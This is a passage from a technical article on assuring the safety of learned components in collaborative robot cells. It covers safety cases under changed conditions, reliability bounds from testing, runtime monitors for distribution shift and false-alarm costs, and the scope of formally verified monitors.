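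A factory can also use both, with a certified sensor to stop the arm and a learned monitor that only slows it earlier or plans around people. If the network misses someone, the factory then loses some production time, provided that the energy limit holds at full speed. The motor line could meet this condition by running the arms permanently at 90% of their normal speed, which would reduce the peak energy from 0.60 J to just under 0.49 J. The movements would take at most 11% longer, which is close to the 9% already lost to the monitor. Staying within the limit for a blunt contact with a free hand would no longer depend on a network detecting a person.

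## What a changed environment does to the safety case

A factory that relies on a learned component to protect people has to argue that the component fails rarely enough. That argument depends on tests done under particular conditions. A later change in those conditions can invalidate the argument in several ways, sometimes even when every statement in the safety file is still true.

### A safety case for the sorting cell

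The table shows a short safety case, with invented figures, for a cell like the simulated version of CORAL, in which the arm brakes when a neural network detects the operator's hands.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the operator reaches towards the moving arm, the arm fails to stop in time in at most 0.1% of reaches |
| Context | One operator works at the belt, the belt gets at least 300 lux, and the camera is in its calibrated position |
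| Evidence | The network missed the hand in 5% of 20,000 test pictures; in braking tests, the arm always stopped in time after a detection |
| Inference | The camera takes three pictures of each reach while there is still time to brake. The arm fails only if the network misses the hand in all three, which happens in 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of reaches |

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine what an assessor has to believe about a safety case: that the context is valid, the evidence is sound and relevant, and the claim follows from the evidence. A changed condition can undermine each of these separately.

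If an experienced operator starts to train a new colleague at the belt, the written context becomes false because it allows for only one operator. The test results are still correct, but they describe a cell with one person in it. Anyone who compares the written context with the hall can notice the difference.

Suppose instead that the factory hands out dark grey gloves. The context does not mention gloves, so it is still true, but all 20,000 test pictures show bare hands. The evidence no longer represents the work, and the miss rate for gloved hands could be far above 5%. Somebody has to look at the test pictures to notice this.

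The inference can fail even if the context and the evidence hold. Suppose the factory fits new lamps that make hands easier to find almost everywhere but cause glare on one part of the belt, where 5% of reaches occur. The network now misses the hand in every picture taken there and in none taken elsewhere. Repeating the picture test would again give a miss rate of 5% and seem to confirm the safety case. But the calculation assumed that misses in the three pictures of a reach are independent, and now they occur together. The arm fails to stop in 5% of reaches instead of 0.0125%, or 400 times as often. Testing whole reaches instead of single pictures would have revealed the difference.

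A learned component's operating context is also hard to describe completely in writing. In the talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) describes a "specification paradox" in which engineers use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the right behaviour, but still have to specify the conditions under which the result is safe.

### Failure rates under different conditions

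Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the difference between the estimated failure rate and the one in operation. Their basic estimate counts every test input equally, whereas some conditions are much more common than others in a real cell. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the work and the component fails at rate rᵢ under it, the overall failure rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ.

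The shares wᵢ are the operating profile. Suppose a component sorts 0.5% of parts wrongly, and a new condition then arises in 10% of cycles, where the component fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate becomes 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.45%, almost five times the original rate.

The new condition causes 82% of these failures. Halving the failure rate under the old conditions would lower the total only to about 2.2%, while halving the rate under the new condition would lower the total to 1.45%. The factory could also keep the total below 1% by limiting the new condition to about 2.6% of cycles.

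The same sum can also help the factory. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe tests that deliberately present difficult conditions more often than normal operation does, so the measured failure rate should be higher than the real one. This works only if the engineers have correctly identified the difficult conditions and the failure rate within each condition is the same in the tests as in operation.

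### Why the distance bound rarely helps

Engineers often know that the inputs have changed but not how well the component handles the new ones. They can still calculate the largest possible rise in the failure rate, which is ½∫|q_t(x) − p(x)| dx, the total variation distance between the distribution of test inputs, p, and the distribution of inputs in operation, q_t. The rise reaches this limit only if the component fails on every input that has become more common and on none that has become rarer.

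In the sorting example, the distance is 0.1 if the new condition never occurred in the tests. The bound therefore allows a failure rate of up to 10.5%, although the real rate is 2.45%. For a safety claim of 0.1%, even a distance of 0.01 would make the bound too loose to be useful.

The bound can be much looser when engineers apply it to whole pictures. Suppose a technician sets the camera to print the date in a corner of each picture. No picture from this year can then be identical to one from last year, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows a failure rate of 100%, even if the date has no effect on the sorting.

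The distance between two sets of pictures is also hard to measure, because practically no picture occurs twice. Engineers can instead compare the shares of a few conditions, such as day and evening work. This gives a usable number, but that number is a bound only if the failure rate within each condition stays the same. A lamp that fades during the evening shift would violate that assumption without changing the shares.

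### What a limited trial can support

On the motor line in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations failed, or 0.6%. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9%. If the true rate were that high, a trial of this size would have a 5% chance of producing two or fewer failures.

For a trial without failures, the upper limit q follows from

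(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05,

which gives roughly q = 3/N. With 3,000 failure-free cycles, the limit is about 0.1%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that this kind of confidence is not a 95% probability that the system meets the limit. It means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

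Both limits assume that trials are independent and conditions don't change. On the motor line, both failures had the same cause and involved the black cable. Two failures in 108 black cables give an upper limit of about 5.7% on the failure rate for that colour. Picking out the colour after seeing the failures probably exaggerates the problem, but a product with more black cables could well have a higher failure rate than the overall figure.

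Dependence between trials can make a failure-free record much weaker evidence of reliability. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes a model in which one failure can make another more likely on the next test. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and nine out of ten failures are followed by another on the next cycle, for example because a patch of glare lasts for several cycles. Failures then come in runs of ten on average, with long failure-free periods between them. The chance of no failures in 3,000 cycles is 74%, compared with 5% if the cycles were independent.

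Engineers usually fix the cause of a failure, as they did on the motor line, and then have to decide whether the old trials still count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failures and earlier successes in the count, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than starting again from zero. On the motor line, the choice would hardly matter. To support a limit of 1%, the engineers would need 304 further failure-free operations if they kept the old record and 299 if they discarded it. If the old record were longer, keeping it could even reduce the number of further operations needed.

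A limit of 0.1% is also weak for a safety function. If an operator reaches towards the arm 100 times an hour, this limit allows one failure every ten hours. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a million hours would require about 300 million failure-free reaches, or more than 340 years of continuous operation. Zhao and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for autonomous vehicles and conclude that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

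### Tests for an uncertain operating profile

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates how a test result changes when the operating profile changes. The paper is about nuclear protection systems, which face several classes of emergency, but a factory can treat conditions such as gloves or evening light as its classes.

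In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes. If the tests match the operating profile, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is 0.1%. One class makes up only 0.2% of the profile and gets six tests. If its share rises to 10.2% and the share of the most common class falls by the same 10 percentage points, the limit rises to 4.0%, although the system and its test results have not changed.

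Six failure-free tests rule out only high failure rates. A component that fails 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all six, so the limit is 39% of 10.2%, or 4.0%. This is better than the 10.1% from the distance bound because it uses the six tests. Bishop and Povyakalo also show how additional tests reduce the limit.

| Tests before the change | 95% upper limit after the change |
|---|---|
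| Original 3,000 | 4.0% |
| 300 more on the rare class | 0.22% |
| 300 more on each of the five classes | 0.1% |

Adding 10% more tests, targeted at the rare condition, removes most of the problem. But the engineers have to recognize that condition as a separate class before the environment changes. If they had counted gloved hands as just hands, they would not have known that only six test reaches involved gloves.

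This is particularly difficult for learned components. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) adjusted a program's reliability bound according to how often each segment of its code would run under the new profile. A typical neural network performs much the same calculation on every image, so engineers cannot separate operating conditions by which code runs. They have to define classes of conditions by domain features such as illuminance and clothing.

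The profile can also guide testing after start-up. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes that engineers monitor how often each condition occurs and redistribute their tests when the frequencies change. After t failure-free tests, the method estimates a condition's contribution to the risk as its share of the work divided by t + 2.

Suppose day work makes up 90% of a cell's cycles and evening work 10%, and the robot has passed all 2,998 day tests and all 98 evening tests. Day work then contributes 0.03% to the estimated probability of failure per cycle, and evening work contributes 0.1%. If the factory raises the evening share to 30%, the evening contribution rises to 0.3%. Another 200 evening tests without a failure would bring it back to 0.1%.

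### How much past safe operation counts

Suppose a cell has run for months without a dangerous failure and the factory then moves it to another hall. Salako and colleagues say that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, allows past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They suggest that this is too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability by much, although they can. It is hard to decide how much weight the old evidence should still have.

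Bayesian inference can combine old and new evidence, but it requires a prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before the tests. Few engineers could justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%. Of the prior distributions that fit these statements, it uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

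Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to an autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions. Applied to the two halls, their assumptions are as follows:

- The component does not change, and its failures are independent and have a constant rate in each hall.
- It has not failed in either hall.
- The assessor is 80% confident, for each hall, that the failure rate is at most 0.01%.
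- The assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate in the new hall is no higher than in the old one.

The factory wants to claim that the failure rate in the new hall is at most 0.1%. Salako and colleagues derived the least favourable prior for such claims. If a failure rate of zero is possible, this prior consists of four cases.

| Probability before any cycles | Failure rate in the old hall | Failure rate in the new hall |
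|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0% | Just over 0.1% |
| 10% | Just over 0.1% | Just over 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01% |

The first safe cycle in the old hall rules out the last case. Each further safe cycle there makes the third case less likely, which raises confidence in the component's safety in the new hall. Safe cycles in the old hall cannot rule out the second case, in which the component was perfect there but is not good enough in the new hall.

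| Safe cycles in the old hall | Confidence that the new hall meets 0.1%, before any cycles there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 82.2% |
| 2,000 | 83.5% |
| 10,000 | 72.0% |

About 160 safe cycles in the new hall would raise confidence as much as 1,000 in the old one. Similarly, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

Surprisingly, 10,000 safe cycles leave the factory less confident than none. A very long safe record fits a failure rate of zero better than one of 0.01%, so it adds weight to the second case, in which the component is perfect in one hall and poor in the other. The assessor's statements do not exclude this case. Salako and colleagues found the same effect and recommend using such results to check whether the stated beliefs are complete. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the benefit as levelling off,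 but their example ends at 1,000 old scenarios, before the decline.

The 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse is the most questionable input. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by noting that difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter, but they do not derive the 90% from these figures. A factory might defend such a number for a move to a brighter hall, but would have no basis for it after a switch to dark gloves. The method also does not apply to CORAL's classifier, which changes as it learns.

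A simpler approach would be to use beliefs about the old conditions as the prior for the new ones. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be too optimistic even when the new conditions are certain to be no worse. Suppose the old failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and that in the new hall a 10% rate would fall to 1% while a 0.1% rate would stay the same. Failure-free operation in the new hall rules out a 10% rate faster than a 1% rate, so the old prior would give too much confidence that the rate is 0.1%.

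After 100 failure-free cycles in the new hall, an assessor who started from the old figures would practically rule out the old worst-case failure rate of 10% and expect a rate of 0.10%. The correct expectation is 0.36%. The worst-case rate is now 1%, which is harder to detect because a component that fails at that rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 cycles without a failure.

### Numbers and qualitative argument

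Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the possibility that the safety argument itself is wrong. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree P that the failure rate is at most q_L, and believes that it cannot exceed q_H even if the argument fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

P × q_L + (1 − P) × q_H.

If the sorting cell has a claimed rate of 0.1%, a confidence in the argument of 90% and a worst credible rate of 5%, the result is 0.59%, nearly six times the claimed rate. If more tests lowered the claimed rate to 0.01%, the result would still be 0.51%. If the factory kept the original claimed rate but raised its confidence in the argument to 99%, for example by checking the lamps, gloves and working habits in the hall, the result would fall to about 0.15%. Once a reasonable number of tests is complete,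 a day of checking assumptions may therefore help more than another thousand tests.

Safe operation reduces this doubt slowly. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor with 80% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would need 1,000 accident-free demands to justify an expected rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate originally claimed.

The formula's weak point is that P and q_H are themselves judgements. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. A factory with only a few cells has no such history, so it should probably use the formula to compare options, not to measure risk.

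Burton and Herd reach the related conclusion that the strength of statistical arguments depends on qualitative assumptions. They use a hierarchy of uncertainty that starts with random variation and statistical confidence, which engineers can calculate. The higher levels, which cover the completeness of the evidence and knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work, depend increasingly on judgement. A limit of 0.1% from 3,000 tests expresses statistical confidence but does not show whether the tests included gloves.

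Some qualitative arguments are stronger than any of these numbers, and they do not require an estimate of how often anything happens. An inspector can confirm that an opaque hood over the belt is in place. An arm too slow to injure anyone remains safe whatever the network misses, provided that the payload, tool and possible contact points stay as assumed.

Other qualitative arguments amount to little more than confidence in the engineers. The claim that "the training data are representative" is one of these unless somebody can list the conditions and the number of pictures for each. Counts expose gaps, such as the class that has six tests but later makes up a tenth of the work.

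Burton and Herd think a convincing safety case may be possible if either the component's behaviour or its task and surroundings are well understood. If both are highly uncertain, they do not think current methods can produce one. For a production cell, this favours keeping the surroundings as constant as practical, because a lamp and a fixture are easier for engineers to understand than a large neural network.

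### Updating the case from operating data

Burton and Herd propose that engineers keep revising the safety case after start-up. If operation confirms the case's assumptions, the factory may be able to relax some restrictions after another assessment. If operation contradicts them, the factory may have to restrict the cell or take it out of service until it has a new safety argument. Machinery law may separately require a new approval.

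*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a way to update estimates of how reliably each safeguard works. Engineers base the first estimate on tests before start-up. They then count how often the safeguard has to act and how often it fails, update the estimate with Bayes' rule, and use the result in the risk assessment.

Suppose the initial estimate for the brake is equivalent to one failure in 200 demands, or 0.5%. In operation, the brake then fails to stop the arm in time on 6 of 300 demands, without injuring anyone. Combining the two gives an updated estimate of 7 failures in 500 demands, or 1.4%. If the operator reaches into the arm's path 50 times a day, the expected number of unprotected reaches rises from one every four days to about two every three days.

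This calculation assumes that the failure rate was the same before and after start-up. The operating data alone give a rate of 2%. If the gloves were introduced after the original tests, those tests no longer belong in the average, and including them makes the brake look better than it is. Engineers need to check whether conditions changed between the two sets of data before combining them.

The log also has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under fixed conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four errors" does not show how many were dangerous. They find that assessments based on such data can be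 dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

The miss rate in a sorting cell also has to be calculated using only the decisions made when a hand was near the arm. If that was the case in only 1,000 of 50,000 decisions, two missed hands mean a miss rate of 0.2%, not 0.004%. The log therefore has to record when a hand was present, as well as the software version, the lighting and other relevant conditions.

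Someone also has to establish what the right decision would have been. If the monitor stops the arm, nobody sees whether the arm would otherwise have hit the hand. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing this from the data recorded before the stop, though the answer then depends on a simulation. If the network misses a hand and the arm happens not to touch it, there may be no record of the failure unless a separate monitor detects it.

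The factory also has to limit the risk while it collects new evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting a new type of system on a small scale and extending its use as safe operation accumulates. After a change of lamps, a factory could likewise run one cell at low speed first and raise the speed in steps. Safe cycles at low speed would show whether the network finds hands under the new lamps, but not whether it finds them early enough at full speed, so each step would need its own braking tests.

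## Detecting changed conditions during operation

A runtime monitor can check in every cycle for changes that staff are likely to overlook, such as a slightly shifted camera or a slowly fading lamp. But it also makes mistakes, and the robot needs a safe response to each alarm.

### Four kinds of monitor

A monitor can measure an assumed condition directly, use the model's confidence, calculate how far an input is from the training data, or check for disagreement with a second sensor or with the task's expected progress. The table gives invented settings for a sorting cell whose camera hangs one metre above the belt.

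| Kind of monitor | Input | Calculation | Alarm threshold | Response | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of light | Light meter beside the belt | Average over one second | Below 300 or above 800 lux | Arm slows, then stops if the reading does not recover | New lamps of equal brightness but another colour |
| Direct measurement of camera position | Picture of four marks on the belt frame | Largest shift of a mark since calibration | 3 pixels, or about 3 mm | Arm stops until a technician recalibrates | The robot's base shifts while camera and belt stay in place |
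| Model's own confidence | Picture of the part | Probability of the likeliest class | Below 90% | Operator sorts the part | A part in silver film that the model calls red with 92.6% confidence |
| Distance from the training data | Features of the picture | Distance from the average training picture | Greater than for 99% of normal pictures | Arm waits while the operator checks | A change that the features do not represent |
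| Disagreement with a second sensor | Part position from a camera and from a laser sensor | Difference between the two | 5 mm | Arm stops before it grips | The bracket that holds both sensors sags |
| Disagreement with expected progress | Gripper position over time | Time since the gripper last moved by 1 cm | Longer than in 99% of successful runs | Arm stops and calls the operator | The arm smoothly completes the wrong movement |

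Direct measurement is the simplest way to detect changed conditions. Engineers can take the alarm threshold from the safety case, and the alarm shows which condition has changed. But they can only measure conditions they have listed, and the sensor has to be in the right place. A light meter at the edge of the belt does not register the operator's shadow in the middle.

A model's confidence is useful only if it matches the model's accuracy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states that confidence should be proportional to error or give the probability of a correct classification. In the second case, about 900 of 1,000 pictures classified with 90% confidence should be correct. Even if CORAL's confidence were accurate in this sense, its threshold of about 0.38 would let the arm act on classifications that are wrong about six times out of ten.

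A common measure of distance from the training data is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z lists the features of the new picture, μ is their average in the training data and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose that brightness and sharpness normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A picture two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1. An equally bright picture that is two standard deviations below average in sharpness has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is very unusual by itself.

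*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar an input is. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs using only data from successful runs. Their outputs nearly agree on familiar inputs and differ more on unfamiliar ones.

A second sensor helps most if the same change does not affect both, so a force sensor is a better check on a camera than another camera under the same lamp. Changed conditions can also affect a monitor that is a neural network, like Neuromeka's workspace monitor.

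### What false alarms cost

Suppose a cell runs for 10,000 cycles, and conditions are outside the assumed range in 1% of them. The monitor detects 95% of these cycles and wrongly flags 2% of the cycles within the range.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the assumed range (100 cycles) | 95 | 5 |
| Inside the assumed range (9,900 cycles) | 198 | 9,702 |

Only about a third of the 293 alarms are real. If a cycle takes 30 seconds and an operator needs two minutes to check an alarm, checking the false alarms takes 6.6 hours in about 83 hours of production, or 8%. The better a factory controls its conditions, the less likely each alarm is to be real. In a steadier hall, where only 0.1% of cycles are outside the range, the same monitor would give 9 or 10 true alarms and 200 false ones.

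Operators who see two false alarms for every real one may begin restarting the arm without looking. If they do this after half of all alarms, they leave about 47 of the 95 real ones unchecked, and the effective detection rate falls from 95% to less than 50%. A response that protects people should therefore take effect before anybody decides whether to believe the alarm.

Requiring two alarms in a row removes many false ones. If false alarms were independent, only about four pairs would occur in 9,900 normal cycles. In practice they tend to cluster, for example while a patch of sunlight crosses the belt, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The monitor would still detect a dead lamp within two or three cycles, but it would miss a problem that lasts for a single cycle, such as one shiny part.

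Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if each alarm ends the attempt and starts a new one. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 in simulation, counting a reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. Their break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = failures per success × saving per failure / cost of a needless reset.

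For OpenVLA-OFT with a monitor that checks whether the gripper is still moving, the break-even rate is 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so letting every run finish would have been more efficient. Even an ideal detector that recognized every failure immediately would break even at a rate of only 2.0–3.3%.

These figures measure only time, because every failure in the simulation was a timeout. If each stop also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate for the same monitor would rise from 1% to about 12%. A factory can accept far more false alarms from a monitor that prevents injuries than from one that saves a few seconds of failed gripping.

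### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The operator needs protection from wrong outputs. A monitor that measures distance from the training data detects unfamiliar inputs, but some of these still produce correct outputs, and some familiar inputs produce wrong ones.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Normal work | An ordinary part lies at an awkward angle and slips from the gripper |
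| Unfamiliar input | Somebody has painted the wall behind the belt, and sorting continues as before | A part in silver film goes into the red box |

Römer and colleagues object to pure novelty detectors because these detectors raise an alarm in any new situation, even one the robot can handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the opposite problem, that a model can also fail on familiar inputs. They distinguish inputs outside the conditions the system was designed for, permitted inputs that the training data barely cover, and well-covered inputs that the model has failed to learn. In a sorting cell, these might be a part from another product line, a permitted part with only three training pictures, and a common part that the classifier still gets wrong. A distance monitor has a reasonable chance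 of detecting the first two, but it would miss the common part, which closely resembles the training data.

*OGAM* (2026) gives an example of failures on familiar inputs. Its monitor checks whether a vision-language-action model attends to the right object. Across four models and reworded instructions, the monitor detected 87–100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful runs. In most of the failures it did not detect, the model attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it.

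Novelty detectors may not measure novelty reliably. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of them measure only whether an input produces unusual features or low confidence in a model trained for another purpose. A network trained to tell red parts from green ones may have learned nothing about surface texture, so a part with a slippery new coating can produce ordinary features.

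Römer and colleagues try to make alarms match actual failures more closely by combining two signals. Their method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if recent inputs are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are unusually scattered. To measure the scatter, the software samples many possible movements for the same picture and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. Simple variance would be misleading, because it can be high when a policy has two equally good ways round an obstacle.

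Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms but also misses more abnormal cycles. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 90 of the 100 abnormal cycles in the earlier example and wrongly flag 5% of the normal ones. If the robot stops only when both raise an alarm, it catches 81 abnormal cycles with about 25 false alarms. If either alarm is enough, it catches 99 with about 965 false alarms. In a shared cell, the robot could slow down when one monitor raises an alarm and stop fully when both do.

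An unfamiliar input matters to the safety case even if the output is right. The painted wall has caused no harm so far, but the tests did not include it. This may not be a reason to stop the arm, though someone should review the logged images and decide whether the earlier test results still apply.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues used to bound the errors in predicted movements, can also set an alarm threshold. If engineers record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful runs, they can limit false alarms to 5% by setting the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores.

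If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The other 95% is called the coverage. The argument assumes that the earlier and new runs are interchangeable, but not that their scores follow any particular distribution. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 earlier runs, and a rate of 1% requires at least 99.

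The guarantee does not cover failures, because this calibration uses only successful runs. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet it too.

A distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new run no longer has an equal chance of taking each place in the ranking of scores. If dimmer lamps raise the scores, far more than 5% of successful runs may trigger an alarm. If new lamps lower the scores of all runs, failing runs can stay below the threshold, and the monitor will look better than before because it raises no false alarms. *Foresight* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds, lists this dependence on matching conditions as a limitation. Any threshold, conformal or not, is reliable only in conditions similar to those it was set for. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested one learned monitor that had a target of 5% false alarms but reached 26.5% on tasks held back for testing.

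In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold. In tests with π0 on a real arm, this raised the F1 score for detecting failures from 0.41 to 0.54. However, so many runs failed that always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues also state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions differ from those in the added runs.

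Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update it after each successful run:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (A − α).

Here A is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. After N successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target even if conditions have changed, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successful runs.

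This guarantee, again, covers only false alarms. If a change raises all the scores, the threshold rises with them, and a justified warning may disappear. The guarantee also applies to the history as a whole, not to each condition separately. In simulation, the false-alarm rate rose to 19–37% when lighting and objects changed together. In a shared cell, the term "success" is also a problem, because the robot can put the part in the right box after nearly hitting the operator.

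### A monitor that learns from every run

Jadhav and colleagues also tested whether a monitor can still recognize failures when conditions change. The monitor reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, and a small neural network turns them into a risk score. After each run, the software uses the robot's success or failure to recalculate only the network's last layer. This calculation fits the weights to all outcomes so far but penalizes moving them away from their original values, so a few unusual runs cannot change the monitor much.

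The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of small real robot arms controlled by four models. They trained each monitor on ten runs of one task and used five more to set its threshold. They then replayed the remaining runs of that task and switched to another task without giving the monitor any signal of the change. The switch also changed the policy's weights, because each task had its own trained version of the policy. The table gives the AUROC after the switch, which here is the chance that a failed run has a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task.

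| Policy | Runs | Unchanged monitor | Monitor retrained from the switch onwards | Monitor updated after every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average of the four | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The unchanged monitor was hardly better than chance after the switch. It had already been weak before, averaging 0.62, which is unsurprising after ten training runs. For π0 the switch did not make it worse, so the updates there improved a monitor that had been poor from the start.

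The updates clearly helped, but with an AUROC of 0.656, the monitor still rated the successful run as riskier than the failed one in about a third of pairs. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors scored 0.53. The updated one reached 0.71 only in runs 21 to 30, against 0.51 for the other. Before the switch, the updated monitor was worse than the unchanged one, at 0.56. A factory usually knows when it changes products and can retrain the monitor then, so the fair comparison is with the fourth column, where the advantage is about 0.04.

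Jadhav and colleagues tested changes in light, camera position and wear only in simulation, where the updated monitor beat the unchanged one on four of five sets of tasks, by 0.02 to 0.05. The method also requires knowing how each run would have ended, so a monitor that often stops the arm has less data to learn from.

### Scores that a clock can match

Published results for failure monitors can be misleading because failed runs often last longer than successful ones. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until the time limit. An alarm that goes off after the usual length of a successful run would then detect most failures without using any sensor data.

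*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER on five tasks, measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The clock equalled or beat FIPER on four tasks, including PushT, where it scored 0.971 against FIPER's 0.712. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

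When the score rewarded early alarms, FIPER still did better than the clock on some tasks, and the clock was never significantly better. The clock has some use in a factory, since an arm that has been trying to grip a part for twice the usual time probably needs help, but it cannot provide early warning. A buyer should ask how well a monitor separates good runs from bad ones at a fixed moment, say three seconds after the start, when elapsed time is the same for every run. Jadhav and colleagues guard against the effect of elapsed time by ignoring everything after the point at which a task's shortest recorded run ended.

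### LeanSafeHRC and what its proofs cover

A monitor with fixed rules avoids the uncertainties of a learned one, but its software can still contain errors. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) expresses the decision rules of a monitor for human-robot collaboration in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so no programmer has to translate a proved design into separate code.

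The monitor receives data on the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and operating mode, the contact force, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with fixed limits and assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own action.

| Risk level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is present, or the person is far enough away | Continue |
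| Warning | The person is fairly close, or the robot is too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | The person is very close, or the force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves that the monitor never chooses an action forbidden at the calculated risk level, and that it lets the robot continue normally only if that level is "safe". The monitor always picks the mildest permitted action, and an additional hazard can raise the risk level but never lower it. These statements hold for every possible combination of inputs, which testing could not establish.

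The proofs do not cover sensing, because Rashid places the acquisition of measurements from physical sensors outside the formal model. Suppose the limit for a protective stop is 1.0 m and a person stands 0.9 m away, but a camera knocked out of position measures 1.3 m. The monitor slows the arm instead of stopping it, and every theorem remains true. If a neural network misses the person and the input therefore records nobody present, the arm continues at full speed. The inputs also have no field for the age or reliability of a measurement, so the monitor cannot tell a frozen image from a current one.

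Whoever builds the cell also chooses the limits. The protective distance changes with the robot's speed but the distance limits do not, so the limits would have to be sufficient at the highest permitted speed. Rashid ran the monitor on seven prepared scenarios, without a physical robot or live sensors. The proofs remove one source of error from a safety case, but that source is fairly small in a cell where the main uncertainty is whether the camera detects the operator.

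### From measurement errors to a safety margin

A monitor can allow for sensor errors if engineers know how large those errors usually are. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity-based Optimization Methods for Robot Systems*, Baek applies methods from metrology, the science of measurement, to the distance and relative speed between a person and a robot. If the system underestimates the speed, it also underestimates the risk, and the robot keeps moving fast when it should slow down.

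For a result f calculated from several measurements xᵢ with independent errors, the standard rule for small errors is

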